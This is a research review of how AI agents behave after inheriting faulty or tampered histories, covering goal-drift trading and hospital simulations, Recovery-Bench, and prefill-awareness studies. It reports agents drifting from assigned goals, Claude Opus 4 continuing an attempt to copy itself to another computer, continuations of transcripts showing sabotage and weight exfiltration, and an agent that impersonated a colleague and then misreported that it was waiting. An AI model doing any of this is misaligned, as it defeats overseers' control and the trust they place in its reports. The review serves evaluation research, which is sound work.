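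Goal drift is the agent's departure from the goal in the system prompt. Menon and colleagues measure it at step $t$ as

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B^{\text{system}}_t - B^{\text{misaligned}}_t}{B^{\text{total}}_t}\right)$$

where $B^{\text{system}}_t$ is the money in stocks that serve the goal, $B^{\text{misaligned}}_t$ is the money in stocks that don't, and $B^{\text{total}}_t$ is the whole budget. If the agent has invested everything, the score is simply the share of the money in the wrong stocks.

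For example, suppose a model inherits \$30 million in low-emission stocks, receives \$10 million and puts all of it into the stock with the best growth forecast. Its score is 0.5 − 0.5 × (10 − 30)/40 = 0.75. If it makes ten such purchases and never sells the old stocks, the score is still 30/130 = 0.23. Selling the old stocks and reinvesting the money in the growth stock would bring the score to 0 immediately. A model that has the correct goal and buys the right stock every quarter can therefore still count as drifting.

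Every newer model inherited the same 30 steps, in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted towards green stocks, and continued for 10 more under the same pressure. When those models ran the first 30 steps themselves, none drifted beyond minor fluctuations, so the pressure alone doesn't explain the drift some showed after taking over. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking continued the drift and generally increased it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both with thinking on, usually identified the right goal but pursued it poorly. Most models' results varied a lot between runs.

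In a second version, the system prompt instructed the agent to minimise emissions until the fund's total fell below 100 million tonnes a quarter, then switch at once to pursuing profit. GPT-4o-mini ran the 32-step emissions phase and the next 10 steps, and a newer model then took over for 10 more. Most of the inherited behaviour was correct when GPT-4o-mini produced it and became wrong only when the goal changed. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within its 10 steps.

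Most of the others identified maximising profit as their current goal and put new money into fast-growing stocks, but they kept the green stocks from the earlier phase. Qwen3-235B did the same in a run it had played from the start. It described two of its green stocks as prime candidates for sale but kept them because it had no explicit order to sell.

When the emissions phase lasted 16 steps instead of 32, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking also recovered fully, and most models drifted less. A longer phase adds both more examples to the transcript and more unwanted stocks to the portfolio, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

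Some of the failures to sell come from unclear instructions. Menon and colleagues had added a line to the original system prompt saying the budget includes earlier investments that the agent can sell. GPT-5-mini consistently recovered fully after the takeover with that line, but struggled to do so without it. The line made little difference to most other models.

### When the history is the model's own

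In the takeover experiments, the history came from a weaker model. Menon and colleagues suspected that models might follow their own history more readily, since some evidence suggests that they recognise and favour their own text. They had each model trade for 15 steps with the profit goal, then changed the goal in the system prompt to minimising emissions and let the same model continue for 10 steps. They counted a model as having adopted the new goal if its average drift from the original profit goal was above 0.8 over those 10 steps.

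The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking consistently kept maximising profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking usually switched, and in one run it wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate" and planned to sell all its high-emission stocks.

That reaction was mistaken, because the model's trades had been right under the old prompt. But after the system prompt is rewritten, a correct history looks to the model like 15 steps of its own errors. The experiment can't show whether a model's own history is harder to abandon than another model's, because no model was tested on the same reversal with another model's trades.

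The table shows which models consistently recovered, or adopted the new goal, in each experiment. The last two columns come from a hospital simulation.

| Model | Trading, takeover under pressure | Trading, takeover after 32-step phase | Trading, own history, new goal | Hospital, takeover under pressure | Hospital, takeover after goal switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
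| GPT-5-mini | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-235B | No | No | No | No | No |

### Does the result carry over to a hospital?

In the hospital simulation, the agent orders the queue in an emergency room. The system prompt tells it to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones whatever their condition, while news alerts and reports of deaths push it to put the sickest first. Drift is the share of insured-uninsured pairs in which the uninsured patient is ahead. Two insured and two uninsured patients make four such pairs, so a queue with one uninsured patient at the front and the other at the back scores 2/4 = 0.5.

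Inherited drift did much less harm in the hospital task. Menon and colleagues suggest that the task is simpler, that run length may matter, and that models may be biased toward treating certain patients first. Ease of repair probably matters too, since the hospital agent can reorder the whole queue in one step, whereas the trader has to notice and sell each bad holding. But the hospital results come from only five random seeds per experiment, and two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking, had also drifted in that task without inheriting anything.

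Many people would reject the assigned goal in the hospital scenario, and the "faulty" history sorts patients by medical need. A model that continues that history could be acting on its values as easily as on habit. In all these experiments, a run is faulty only relative to the system prompt, whereas a wrong order number is wrong by any standard.

### Imitation or obedience?

Arike and colleagues suspected that drift comes from pattern-matching, in which a model continues whatever behaviour fills its context. They tested this by filling the agent's earlier turns with meaningless sentences while keeping the user messages. They found that drift rose with the number of such turns, though most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. An agent that copied these sentences perfectly would never call a trading tool, which counts as maximum drift. The test therefore suggests that agents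 imitate their history, but it doesn't show that they adopt a different goal from it.

Giving the user's messages more weight than the system prompt is a poor explanation of inherited drift. Menon and colleagues tested this by having a user message directly contradict the system prompt's goal, with no history or other pressure. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, yet it inherited drift more often than any other model. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user, but they reliably adopted the new goal in the reversal test.

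Qwen3-235B's wording after the takeover fits imitation better. Its messages had headings much like GPT-4o-mini's and described the fund's commitment to sustainability. When it traded from the start, it wrote in plain paragraphs about maximising profit. However, these examples come from a few selected transcripts.

### Starting from a failed terminal session

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a benchmark that tests whether a model can finish a task another agent has failed, rather than whether it returns to a goal, as in the trading simulation. Letta, a company that builds agents meant to learn from experience, had GPT-4o-mini attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench, in which agents work by typing commands into a computer terminal, and kept only the failed attempts. Other models then started from what a failed attempt had left behind, such as a broken function or a misapplied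 patch.

Letta used three starting conditions:

- **Environment only.** The files are as the failed run left them, and the new agent receives no account of what happened.
- **Environment and summary.** The agent also receives a summary of the earlier actions.
- **Environment and full history.** The agent receives every action from the failed run.

The gap between a clean start and the environment-only condition measures the harm from the damaged environment, and any further drop measures the harm from the added text. Success fell considerably with the damaged environment alone, fell further with the summary, and was lowest with the full history. No condition pairs the faulty history with a clean environment, which would make little sense because the history would describe file changes that never happened. Pakhomov and colleagues found, by contrast, that cleaning an agent's history hurts when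 the environment still contains the error. Both results could hold, because a faulty history can mislead an agent and also be its only record of what needs repair.

The five tested models solved an average of 26.3% of tasks from a clean start and 11.2% on Recovery-Bench. Part of this drop may come from the choice of tasks, because Recovery-Bench leaves out any task that GPT-4o-mini solved, and those are probably among the easiest.

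The models also ranked differently on Recovery-Bench than from a clean start. Claude Sonnet 4 came first from a clean start, with 34.8%, but third on Recovery-Bench. GPT-5 solved only 20.2% from a clean start but came first on Recovery-Bench. o4-mini had the lowest clean score but did much better than GPT-4.1 at recovery. Letta concludes that recovery is a separate ability from solving tasks from scratch. The later workshop paper, *Recovery-Bench*, repeats the GPT-5 result and calls it a significant improvement. This refers to GPT-5's rank and doesn't mean that it solved more tasks from a failed state than from a clean one. With five models and an average near 11%, a difference of a few tasks could change the order.

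A takeover can lower success even when nothing has gone wrong. *ContinuityBench* interrupts ordinary runs at chosen points and has an agent resume them. With GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash on three agent benchmarks, average success was 41.7% without an interruption and 28.0% with one. Agents did better with a structured summary alone than with the summary plus the full action history in 11 of 18 comparisons, which weakly supports Letta's finding that more history does more harm.

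Letta doesn't appear to have published Recovery-Bench scores for newer models, and terminal agents have improved greatly since. *ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 82.7% for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a newer version of the benchmark Recovery-Bench was built from. It is unclear whether such models' success rates still fall by more than half when they inherit a failed session.

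Xie and colleagues use a similar set-up to produce training data. Any such experiment has to keep the program that checks whether a task succeeded from changing the files the next agent inherits, so the team pauses the virtual machine when an attempt ends and saves its state before running the check.

### Errors in the plan

There is little published evidence on whether agents recover from a wrong step in their own plan. ParaRecover inserts such errors, but it also requires agents to reflect, which prompts them to look for mistakes. Most other studies that seem relevant change something other than the agent's plan.

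Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, describes a condition called planner-output corruption. A simulated robot arm must pick up a block and place it in a target area. Llama-3 writes the plan as a series of JSON steps, such as moving, gripping and releasing. Joy's software then deletes required fields from the plan or cuts its text short. A validator rejects the damaged plan, the robot receives an empty one, and the episode ends.

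Llama-3 had a 0% success rate in this condition, and a scripted planner had 100%. Joy attributes the gap to the interface, not to Llama-3's reasoning. The scripted planner's output never passes through JSON, so this fault can't affect it. No model reads the damaged plan or continues from it, so the experiment shows that one missing field can stop a robot, but not whether a model can recover from a flawed plan.

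Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) gave agents poor plans in *From Plan to Action*. They ran a coding agent with four different models on real software bugs. The usual plan in its system prompt is to explore the code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug, and validate the fix. They removed a phase, added phases, changed the order or removed the whole plan. The study had 21,120 runs in all.

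Removing only the reproduction or validation phase from the plan generally hurt performance more than giving no plan. This was partly because DeepSeek-R1, without the reproduction phase, wrote tool calls as plain text in 349 cases, which led to repeated errors until the run ended. When the plan put the fix before the reproduction test, Devstral-small, a model specialised in coding, often wrote the test first anyway. DeepSeek-V3 often followed the new order and solved about as many problems as before.

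Reminding agents of the standard plan every five steps improved success, which suggests that a plan loses influence as the history grows. A flawed plan at the start of a long run might therefore also lose influence, unless the harness keeps repeating it. However, these plans were instructions from the developer, and the faulty ones were incomplete or badly ordered, not false. An agent might respond differently to a false step in its own earlier turn.

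Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing false steps in *AgentPerturb*. They removed, added or falsified information in four places: the user's request, procedure documents, context carried over from earlier work, and tool descriptions. They tested ten recent models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. On the one covering banking, consulting and law, incorrect procedures did slightly more damage than any other combination of change and location, averaged over the five models with detailed results. On the other, missing information in the user's request did by far the most harm.

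Xu and colleagues also read all 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed after succeeding on the unaltered task. In 27 of them, the model never remarked that anything might be wrong. In 13, its first visible error was to accept a corrupted value and carry it forward. In the one run where the model clearly stated a problem, it ended up giving up on the task. These figures don't estimate how often agents notice bad information, because the audit left out every run in which the agent recovered. The 30 runs also include all kinds of alteration, not just faulty procedures.

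Natural failures suggest that plan errors deserve more study. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough to correct the problem in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

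In one run, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Each later turn seems reasonable if the message really did reach Alex. A test that inserts only one bad tool call would miss this kind of failure, because the damage comes from that false belief. All 95 runs in the study had failed, so it can't show how often agents recover from an early error. The annotations also depend on a single model's reading of the runs.

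### Does one off-course call lead to another?

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, looked for such a chain of errors in ordinary runs, using data from 22 models that each attempted 108 tool-use tasks three times. For each task, Lee listed the tools used in more than half of the successful runs, excluding runs by the tested model's own family, and counted a call to any other tool as off course. Lee then studied cases in which the same model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed at the same task.

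After a call to a usual tool, the next call was off course 18.1% of the time. After an off-course call, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off course, or roughly 41%. The increase was 24.7 points in runs that eventually failed and 20.7 in runs that succeeded. The estimate compares calls within the same run, so the increase isn't simply the result of some runs being worse throughout.

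Lee describes this as evidence of a causal mechanism in which each deviation makes the next more likely. The data are consistent with that, but they can't establish it:

- An unusual tool isn't necessarily a wrong one. A valid alternative route to the answer may need several unusual calls in a row.
- Something that changes during the run could cause both calls. If a usual tool stops working, the agent may need a series of detours.
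- Agents retried a failed tool in about 47% of error events, whether or not the run later succeeded. If the failed tool is an unusual one, the retry counts as a second off-course call even though the agent has only tried the same thing twice.

Lee acknowledges that some unobserved difference between runs might cause both the deviations and the failures. As a test, Lee proposes splitting runs three quarters of the way through and steering one branch back towards the usual tools, which would show whether returning to the usual path helps. Testing whether one deviation causes the next would require inserting the same off-course call into half of a set of otherwise identical runs and counting the deviations that follow.

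## Can models tell that the inserted text is not theirs, and does that distort the results?

Nothing in a transcript marks the `cancel_order(4417)` call as inserted, but a model might still infer from the wording that it didn't write it. If it then treats the call as somebody else's error, restores the order and cancels the right one, the experimenter will record a recovery. But the model was reacting to tampering, and it might have overlooked the same mistake in its own work.

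*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* tries to measure this risk in detail, and it separates detection from resistance. A model detects a prefill if it correctly says, when asked, that some of its earlier text was inserted. It resists a prefill if it moves from the inserted position back towards its usual answer, whether or not it mentions anything odd.

### A test with no right answers

A model that refuses to continue a harmful prefill may be objecting to the harm without noticing that the text isn't its own, so the researchers used trivial preferences instead. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 questions such as "Tea or coffee?", of which 1,527 remained after deduplication. Each tested model answered seven rewordings of every question, and the researchers kept only the questions on which it chose the same option all seven times. Claude Opus 4.5 had 652 of these stable preferences and DeepSeek V3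 had 346. Eight models accepted prefills and had enough stable preferences to test.

The researchers then inserted text that argued for one of the options, in one of three places:

- in the model's reasoning, cut off mid-sentence (thinking tampering)
- at the start of its visible answer, also cut off mid-sentence (direct-answer tampering)
- in a complete earlier answer, after which the user asks for one final choice (past-round tampering)

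Some of the inserted text argued against the model's preference and some argued for it. In the main experiment, the tested model had been told to write the text in a separate conversation, so the prefill was in its own words even when it took a position the model wouldn't normally take.

After the continuation, a new user message asked whether any of the model's earlier text had been inserted. The model had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. GPT-5 separately judged whether the model's final choice still matched the prefill.

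### Detecting a prefill and resisting it

Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the prefills that opposed its preference, depending on the placement, and never disowned its own untouched responses. The study combines the two kinds of error into one score:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(P(\text{not me} \mid \text{tampered}) + P(\text{me} \mid \text{untampered})\big)$$

Opus 4.5 scored about 68% on tampered reasoning, or (0.35 + 1)/2, and about 55% on tampered earlier answers, or (0.09 + 1)/2, where guessing gives 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected more, including 89% of tampered reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 detected almost nothing.

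These rates depend heavily on how the model is asked. In a separate comparison, letting Opus 4.5 reason before answering raised its balanced accuracy on opposing reasoning from 72% to 96%. With the strongest prompting the researchers tried, it detected 95% of tampered reasoning. Its accuracy was lower in every condition when the question didn't mention prefill attacks.

Detection and resistance often came apart. The table shows how often Opus 4.5 did one without the other when the prefill opposed its preference.

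| Inserted text | Detected it but kept its position | Abandoned its position without detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier answer | 4% | 28% |

Across all models, placements and directions, the correlation between balanced detection accuracy and the resistance rate was only 0.08, so conditions with more detection did not generally have more resistance. Detection and resistance could still be linked within a condition, and they appear to be for tampered reasoning. Opus 4.5 resisted 48.6% of tampered-reasoning prefills. About 24% of its responses both detected and resisted the prefill, and about 40% did neither, so it resisted in roughly 69% of the cases it detected and 38% of the cases it didn't.

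Part of that link may come from resistance leading models to suspect tampering, because they are asked about authorship after they answer. In one case, Opus 4.5's reasoning favoured saltwater, but it answered freshwater. It then cited the contradiction, which its own resistance had created, as evidence of tampering.

### Style gives the text away, and preference drives the response

The researchers also had four other models rephrase the inserted text while keeping its arguments. Rephrasing multiplied the odds of detection (the chance of detecting the insertion divided by the chance of missing it) by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Haiku 4.5, compared with text in the model's own words. It did not change the odds for Gemini 3 Flash. Rephrasing had almost no consistent effect on resistance.

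The position the text argued for, by contrast, affected resistance more than detection. Arguing against the model's preference multiplied the odds of resistance by 6.5 to 32.4, depending on the model, but the odds of detection by only 1.7 to 3.7 in the four models with non-negligible detection rates. Opus 4.5 also resisted far more often on questions where its preference was more consistent, while its detection rate hardly changed.

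Even models that seemed unable to detect prefills sometimes detected an extreme change of style. Gemma 3 27B detected 1.0% of prefills rewritten in capital letters with many exclamation marks, but 95.7% of those rewritten in "uwu" speech, a cutesy internet style full of stutters. Qwen3-coder detected only 4.4% of the "uwu" prefills.

When asked to explain its verdict, Opus 4.5 most often said the voice sounded wrong if the text was inserted at the start of an answer (76.6% of explanations) or in an earlier answer (68.5%). When the text was inserted in the reasoning, 97.0% of explanations cited an odd structure, chiefly the visible thinking tag from the researchers' workaround for closed models. The 95% detection rate may therefore overstate how easily the model would spot an edit to its real reasoning. But the tag can't fully explain that rate, because the untampered responses the study prints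 for this condition also contain one, and Opus 4.5 didn't disown its untampered responses.

A wrong order number is more like an unwelcome preference than an unfamiliar style, because it contradicts something the model can check. If a model resists it, that is weak evidence that the model noticed a forgery. A further test on 331 moral and safety-related questions supports this. Opus 4.5 resisted 86.8% of the opposing reasoning on these questions, compared with 48.7% on the trivial ones, but its detection accuracy was lower, at 52.7% (close to chance) compared with 67.2%.

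In the 493 continuations where a model resisted, it blamed the question or took responsibility for the mistake, and almost never disowned the inserted text. In one example, the inserted answer said that it was wrong to wake a niece for school. Opus 4.5 reversed this and called its first response "overthinking it to an absurd degree". Experimenters hope a model will respond to an injected error this way, as though the error were its own.

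### Who wrote this agent run?

In longer transcripts, models could sometimes tell their own runs from those of other models, but the result varied with the kind of task and the wording of the question. The researchers collected runs from six models on SWE-bench (a benchmark of real software bugs) and in simulated chats and agent tasks. They then loaded each run into a model's history and asked the model whether it had written the assistant messages. The table shows some of the balanced accuracies.

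| Model and transcripts | Standard question | No mention of insertion | Reason first | Detailed description of prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, SWE-bench | 80.0% | 53.7% | 52.2% | 76.7% |
| Opus 4.6, SWE-bench | 54.3% | 52.7% | 78.0% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5.2, SWE-bench | 41.0% | 42.2% | 55.0% | 58.2% |
| Opus 4.5, chats | 52.3% | 55.2% | 50.5% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2, chats | 74.0% | 53.5% | 65.8% | 72.9% |

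Letting Opus 4.5 reason first improved its detection on the preference questions but erased its advantage on SWE-bench, so no single wording maximizes detection in every setting.

Some of the models' apparent skill at recognizing their own work came from clues that have little to do with authorship. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini model were more likely to claim a SWE-bench run as their own if it had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful run by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and wrote, "I remember the whole thinking process." Opus 4.6 tended to make the opposite error, denying that it had produced most of its own successful runs as well as those of other models.

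Success bias is a particular problem for experiments with injected errors, because the error makes the run look like a failure. A model that generally labels failed runs as not its own would label a faulty history that way even if it had written all of it.

Formatting was another clue. Removing the hidden Inspect tags from GPT-5.2's messages changed Opus 4.5's rate of authorship answers by 24 percentage points on chat transcripts. On SWE-bench runs, the rate moved about 9 points in the other direction, but that comparison had only 47 runs per side.

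### Runs that have already gone badly wrong

A misalignment-continuation test checks whether a model carries on when it is started partway through a run in which an agent is already doing something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research or copying its own weights to an outside server. The researchers used 500 invented transcripts that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and Claude Sonnet 4 screened for realism. They cut each one before a misaligned message in its last quarter and had the tested model write the next step.

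GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 94% of cases, and the much older Claude 3 Haiku in about 58%. Models openly acknowledged the earlier misconduct less often. Opus 4.5 did so in about 48% of cases, and most models in fewer than 10%.

When the researchers asked Opus 4.5 whether it had written the earlier messages, it correctly denied writing them in 88% of the transcripts. However, the test has no false-positive control, which would require transcripts in which Opus 4.5 had itself committed comparable misconduct. Those are hard to obtain. Without them, we can't tell whether the model recognised the inserted text or would deny any misconduct that serious. The preference benchmark has a false-positive control, but its questions are much further from the behaviour that safety researchers care about.

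### Models rarely object unprompted

In most recovery experiments, the model is never asked whether it wrote the inserted text, so what matters is whether it notices on its own. The researchers tested this by replacing one assistant message with text from another source in each of 198 ordinary conversations. When asked to rate how suspicious a message was, Opus 4.6 gave a randomly chosen replacement a higher score than a randomly chosen original about 80% of the time. GPT-4.1 Mini did so 34% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

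The same models then received the conversations with only a request to continue them. Across 14 models and 38,808 continuations, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its continuations. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, the researchers had replaced a reply with a passage about LangChain, a software library. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the passage as certain to be an insertion when asked, but when it was only continuing the conversation, it ignored the passage and returned to the original subject.

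Other work also finds little reliable recognition. In *Prefill awareness*, an earlier write-up by four of the same researchers, Africa, Souly and colleagues called the ability inconsistent and shallow. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* also cites a 2025 study of edited reasoning by Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues, titled *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering*. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) found that none of ten open-weight models reliably recognised prefilled output.

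These findings are compatible with Opus 4.5's 95% result, which comes from one model given a prompt designed to get it to look for tampering. The newest models in the June 2026 study were Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each released several generations since. Claude models did best on most of the detection tests, so the low detection rates for open models are a poor guide to how current closed models would do.

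### Which way would awareness push a recovery score?

Let $d$ be the share of runs in which the model recognises the forged step, $r_a$ its recovery rate in those runs and $r_u$ its recovery rate in the rest. The measured recovery rate is

$$R = d\,r_a + (1-d)\,r_u \qquad\text{so}\qquad R - r_u = d\,(r_a - r_u)$$

The distortion can't be larger than $d$, and its direction depends on whether recognising the forgery helps or hinders recovery. In Opus 4.5's results for tampered reasoning, $d$ is about 0.35, $r_a$ about 0.69 and $r_u$ about 0.38 (counting resistance as recovery). If detection caused the extra resistance, it accounted for about 10 points of the model's 48.6% resistance rate. But in some cases, resisting may have led the model to detect the tampering.

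The bigger uncertainty is the value of $d$. The distortion is less than one point if $d$ equals the rate at which models mention tampering unprompted, but it could be almost any size if $d$ equals the rate under the strongest prompting. A model might also act on a suspicion it never writes down, and these experiments can't rule that out because they record only behaviour.

Awareness would raise the score if a model finds it easier to reject a step it regards as someone else's. Tsui's comparison makes this plausible, because many models correct the same mistake much more easily when it appears in a user's message. Similarly, according to *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 generally continued an attempt to copy itself to another computer once it believed it had begun the attempt.

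Awareness of the prefill could also lower the score. An agent that disowns the wrong cancellation might tell the customer that someone else has interfered with the account and stop, leaving order 4417 cancelled. That may be a sensible response to a break-in, but a scoring program would count it as a failure to recover. Recognising a prefill doesn't always lead a model to reject it. Opus 4.5 disowned about 35% of the opposing answer openings, but in about 80% of those cases it had kept to the prefilled position. Text from another source can lower the score even if the model doesn't detect the insertion. For example, QwQ recovered less often after another model's opening.

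I think detection is more likely to distort comparisons between models than to distort any single model's score. In the preference test, detection rates for tampered reasoning ranged from almost zero in DeepSeek V3 to 89% in Sonnet 4.5. If both models receive the same mistake written in a third model's style, Sonnet may correct it more often partly because it doesn't sound like Sonnet.

### Countermeasures and their limits

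Matching the model's style is the best-tested remedy. The researchers showed each model five of its own ordinary responses before it wrote the text to insert. Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to zero for answer openings and from 9% to zero for earlier answers. Sonnet 4.5's rate for reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. Resistance fell too, though by less. The method works even for models that reject prefills at the end of a history, because they only have to write the text. But the researchers measured detection with their basic question, so models might still detect the forgery if given a stronger prompt. Having another model imitate the style is less promising, because several models found imitations and paraphrases slightly more suspicious than ordinary replacements in the 198 conversations.

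Inserting the tested model's own failures avoids text from another author. It also supplies the control that the misalignment test lacked, because the model did write the text and any "not me" answer is a false positive. However, the experimenter needs enough failures on tasks the model can otherwise solve, and there may be few. Success bias also remains, so a model may deny writing a failure it produced.

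Removing artefacts means checking the raw request for hidden tags, unusual tool-call formats and any other differences between real and inserted turns. This is worth doing in every study, but experimenters can miss clues that the model notices. Opus 4.5, for example, detected tags that weren't visible in the transcript viewer.

Asking the model who wrote the inserted text, once it has finished its continuation, gives an estimate of detection without changing the run. Asking or warning it earlier changes the behaviour under study. A system prompt that warned Opus 4.5 about possible prefills raised its resistance by 17 to 45 points, but also made it abandon its own untampered earlier answers in 12% of cases, up from 1%. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) used a similar warning, telling Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that there was a 50% chance researchers had written the start of its response. That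 suits a study of self-recognition but would distort a study of recovery.

Experimenters who ask a model whether it wrote the inserted text should ask the same question after clean runs and after runs where the model failed on its own. They should also use more than one wording, because Opus 4.5's accuracy in answering on SWE-bench ranged from 52.2% to 80.0% depending on how the researchers asked. Even with these controls, a "not me" answer shows only that the model can identify the text when asked, and it may have inferred the answer from its own correction.

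A study can then report recovery rates separately for runs in which the model disowned the mistake and runs in which it didn't. If the rates are close, awareness probably isn't driving the result. If they differ, the gap is hard to interpret because the mistakes a model disowns may also be the most obvious ones. To test the effect of style directly, a study could randomly assign runs to a foreign-sounding or a style-matched version of the same mistake.

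## Does practice on prefilled mistakes teach recovery?

Developers can use the same prefilled mistakes to test a model and to train it. For example, a developer can take the shop transcript that ends with the mistaken `cancel_order(4417)` and adjust the model's weights to make good continuations more likely. The developer leaves the mistaken call out of the training signal so that the model learns to repair the mistake without learning to make it.

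A developer can train a model to repair a prefilled mistake by imitation or by reinforcement learning. In imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning, someone writes the correction, such as an apology followed by calls to `restore_order(4417)` and `cancel_order(4471)`, and training makes each token of that text more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several continuations, a program checks how each one ends, and training makes the successful ones more probable. This rewards any repair that works, but the model must sometimes find one on its own.

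Models trained to imitate corrections of planted mistakes have learned very little about correcting their own. Reinforcement learning that starts from a model's own mistakes has worked better, though only in one small model and on mathematics.

### Imitating written corrections

An example from self-driving shows why training on planted errors looked promising. Wu, Kapur and colleagues describe a driving system that learned only from examples of correct driving. On a real car, it slowly drifted until it straddled the lane boundary. Its developers fixed this by randomly shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the system to steer back.

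Wu, Kapur and colleagues tried the same idea on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku, with three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on correct solutions only. They trained the other on data in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four planted errors, each followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the right step. The loss excluded the wrong steps, so the model practised admitting and fixing errors but not making them.

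Practice with planted errors improved accuracy only modestly. On multiplication, it added less than 5 points for every model, even for Llama-3.2, which solved only 2.0% of the problems after ordinary training. On Sudoku, it added roughly 10 points for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 and nothing for Gemma-3.

The models had learned to correct mostly planted errors. The researchers cut solutions just after the first error and checked whether the model's next step identified the mistake and whether the step after that was right. The steep drops in recognition described earlier come from this test. Even in the best case, Qwen2.5 on multiplication, recognition fell from 100% for planted errors to 78% for natural ones, and correction fell from 99% to 40%. When Qwen2.5 failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the same wrong step a quarter of the time.

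Wu, Kapur and colleagues first suspected that checking a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it. They added Sudoku because a wrong move there is easy to spot, but recognition of natural errors fell sharply on Sudoku too. The planted errors were also realistic in kind. In 70% of Qwen2.5's faulty multiplications, the rules that generated the planted errors gave the model's exact error a probability above 15%. The remaining explanation is the one mentioned earlier, that the rules missed the context of each error.

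Context could matter because a planted error, like the errors injected in tests, usually comes where the model knows the right step, while a natural error usually comes where it doesn't. This would also explain the repeated steps, though Wu, Kapur and colleagues leave the mechanism open. However, their "natural" errors came from the version trained on correct solutions, not from the version that had practised on errors.

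Their result also matters for testing, because a developer who trains and tests a model on planted errors could report excellent recognition even if the model misses most of its own mistakes.

### Reinforcement learning from the model's own wrong starts

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, prefilled the model's own mistakes to get more training out of problems it already solves nearly every time. Their algorithm, a variant of GRPO, compares a model's attempts at the same question, so the model learns nothing if every attempt succeeds. A model that is right 95% of the time gets all of its 16 attempts right in $0.95^{16}$, or 44%, of cases.

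They used a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and 7,500 competition maths problems. The procedure had four steps:

1. Sample 128 attempts at every problem and keep the 2,147 problems that the model solved 121 to 127 times.
2. Take one wrong attempt at each of these problems and cut it at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length.
3. Sample continuations from each cut and keep the cut from which the model succeeds closest to half the time.
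4. Put that wrong beginning in the open thinking block, let the model continue, and reward it only if the final answer is right.

A cheaper version cuts every wrong attempt at the halfway point and skips the third step.

The recovery test used 131 questions that every compared model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. For each question, each model continued one of its own wrong answers, again cut off at 10% to 90%. Every model's accuracy fell as the wrong beginning grew longer, but it fell much more slowly for the two models that had practised on wrong starts. The table gives the results for cuts at 30%, and for the same test on beginnings of right answers. The first column of figures is average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

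| Training | Benchmarks | 131 questions, no prefill | After 30% of a wrong answer | After 30% of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Same problems, no wrong starts | 40.7% | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| New problems of medium difficulty | 44.0% | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Wrong starts, chosen cut | 44.5% | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |
| Wrong starts, cut halfway | 44.3% | 52.9% | 49.6% | 65.2% |

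The most useful comparison is the third row, where training on new problems raised benchmark accuracy almost as much as training on wrong starts, but made the model slightly worse at continuing from one. So better recovery was not just a by-product of better mathematics.

After a right beginning, the models that had practised on wrong starts did about 5 points worse than the untrained model (last column). Kim, Shrestha and colleagues call this a mild trade-off. The untrained model did 32 points better after a right beginning than after a wrong one, and that gap shrank to 19 and 16 points in the two trained models. The gap would shrink if the models had become better at spotting errors, but also if they simply relied less on whatever came before. The drop after right beginnings suggests that the second explanation accounts for some of the change. Relying less on earlier text could hurt an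 agent, because its history also contains facts it needs, such as the result of looking up order 4471.

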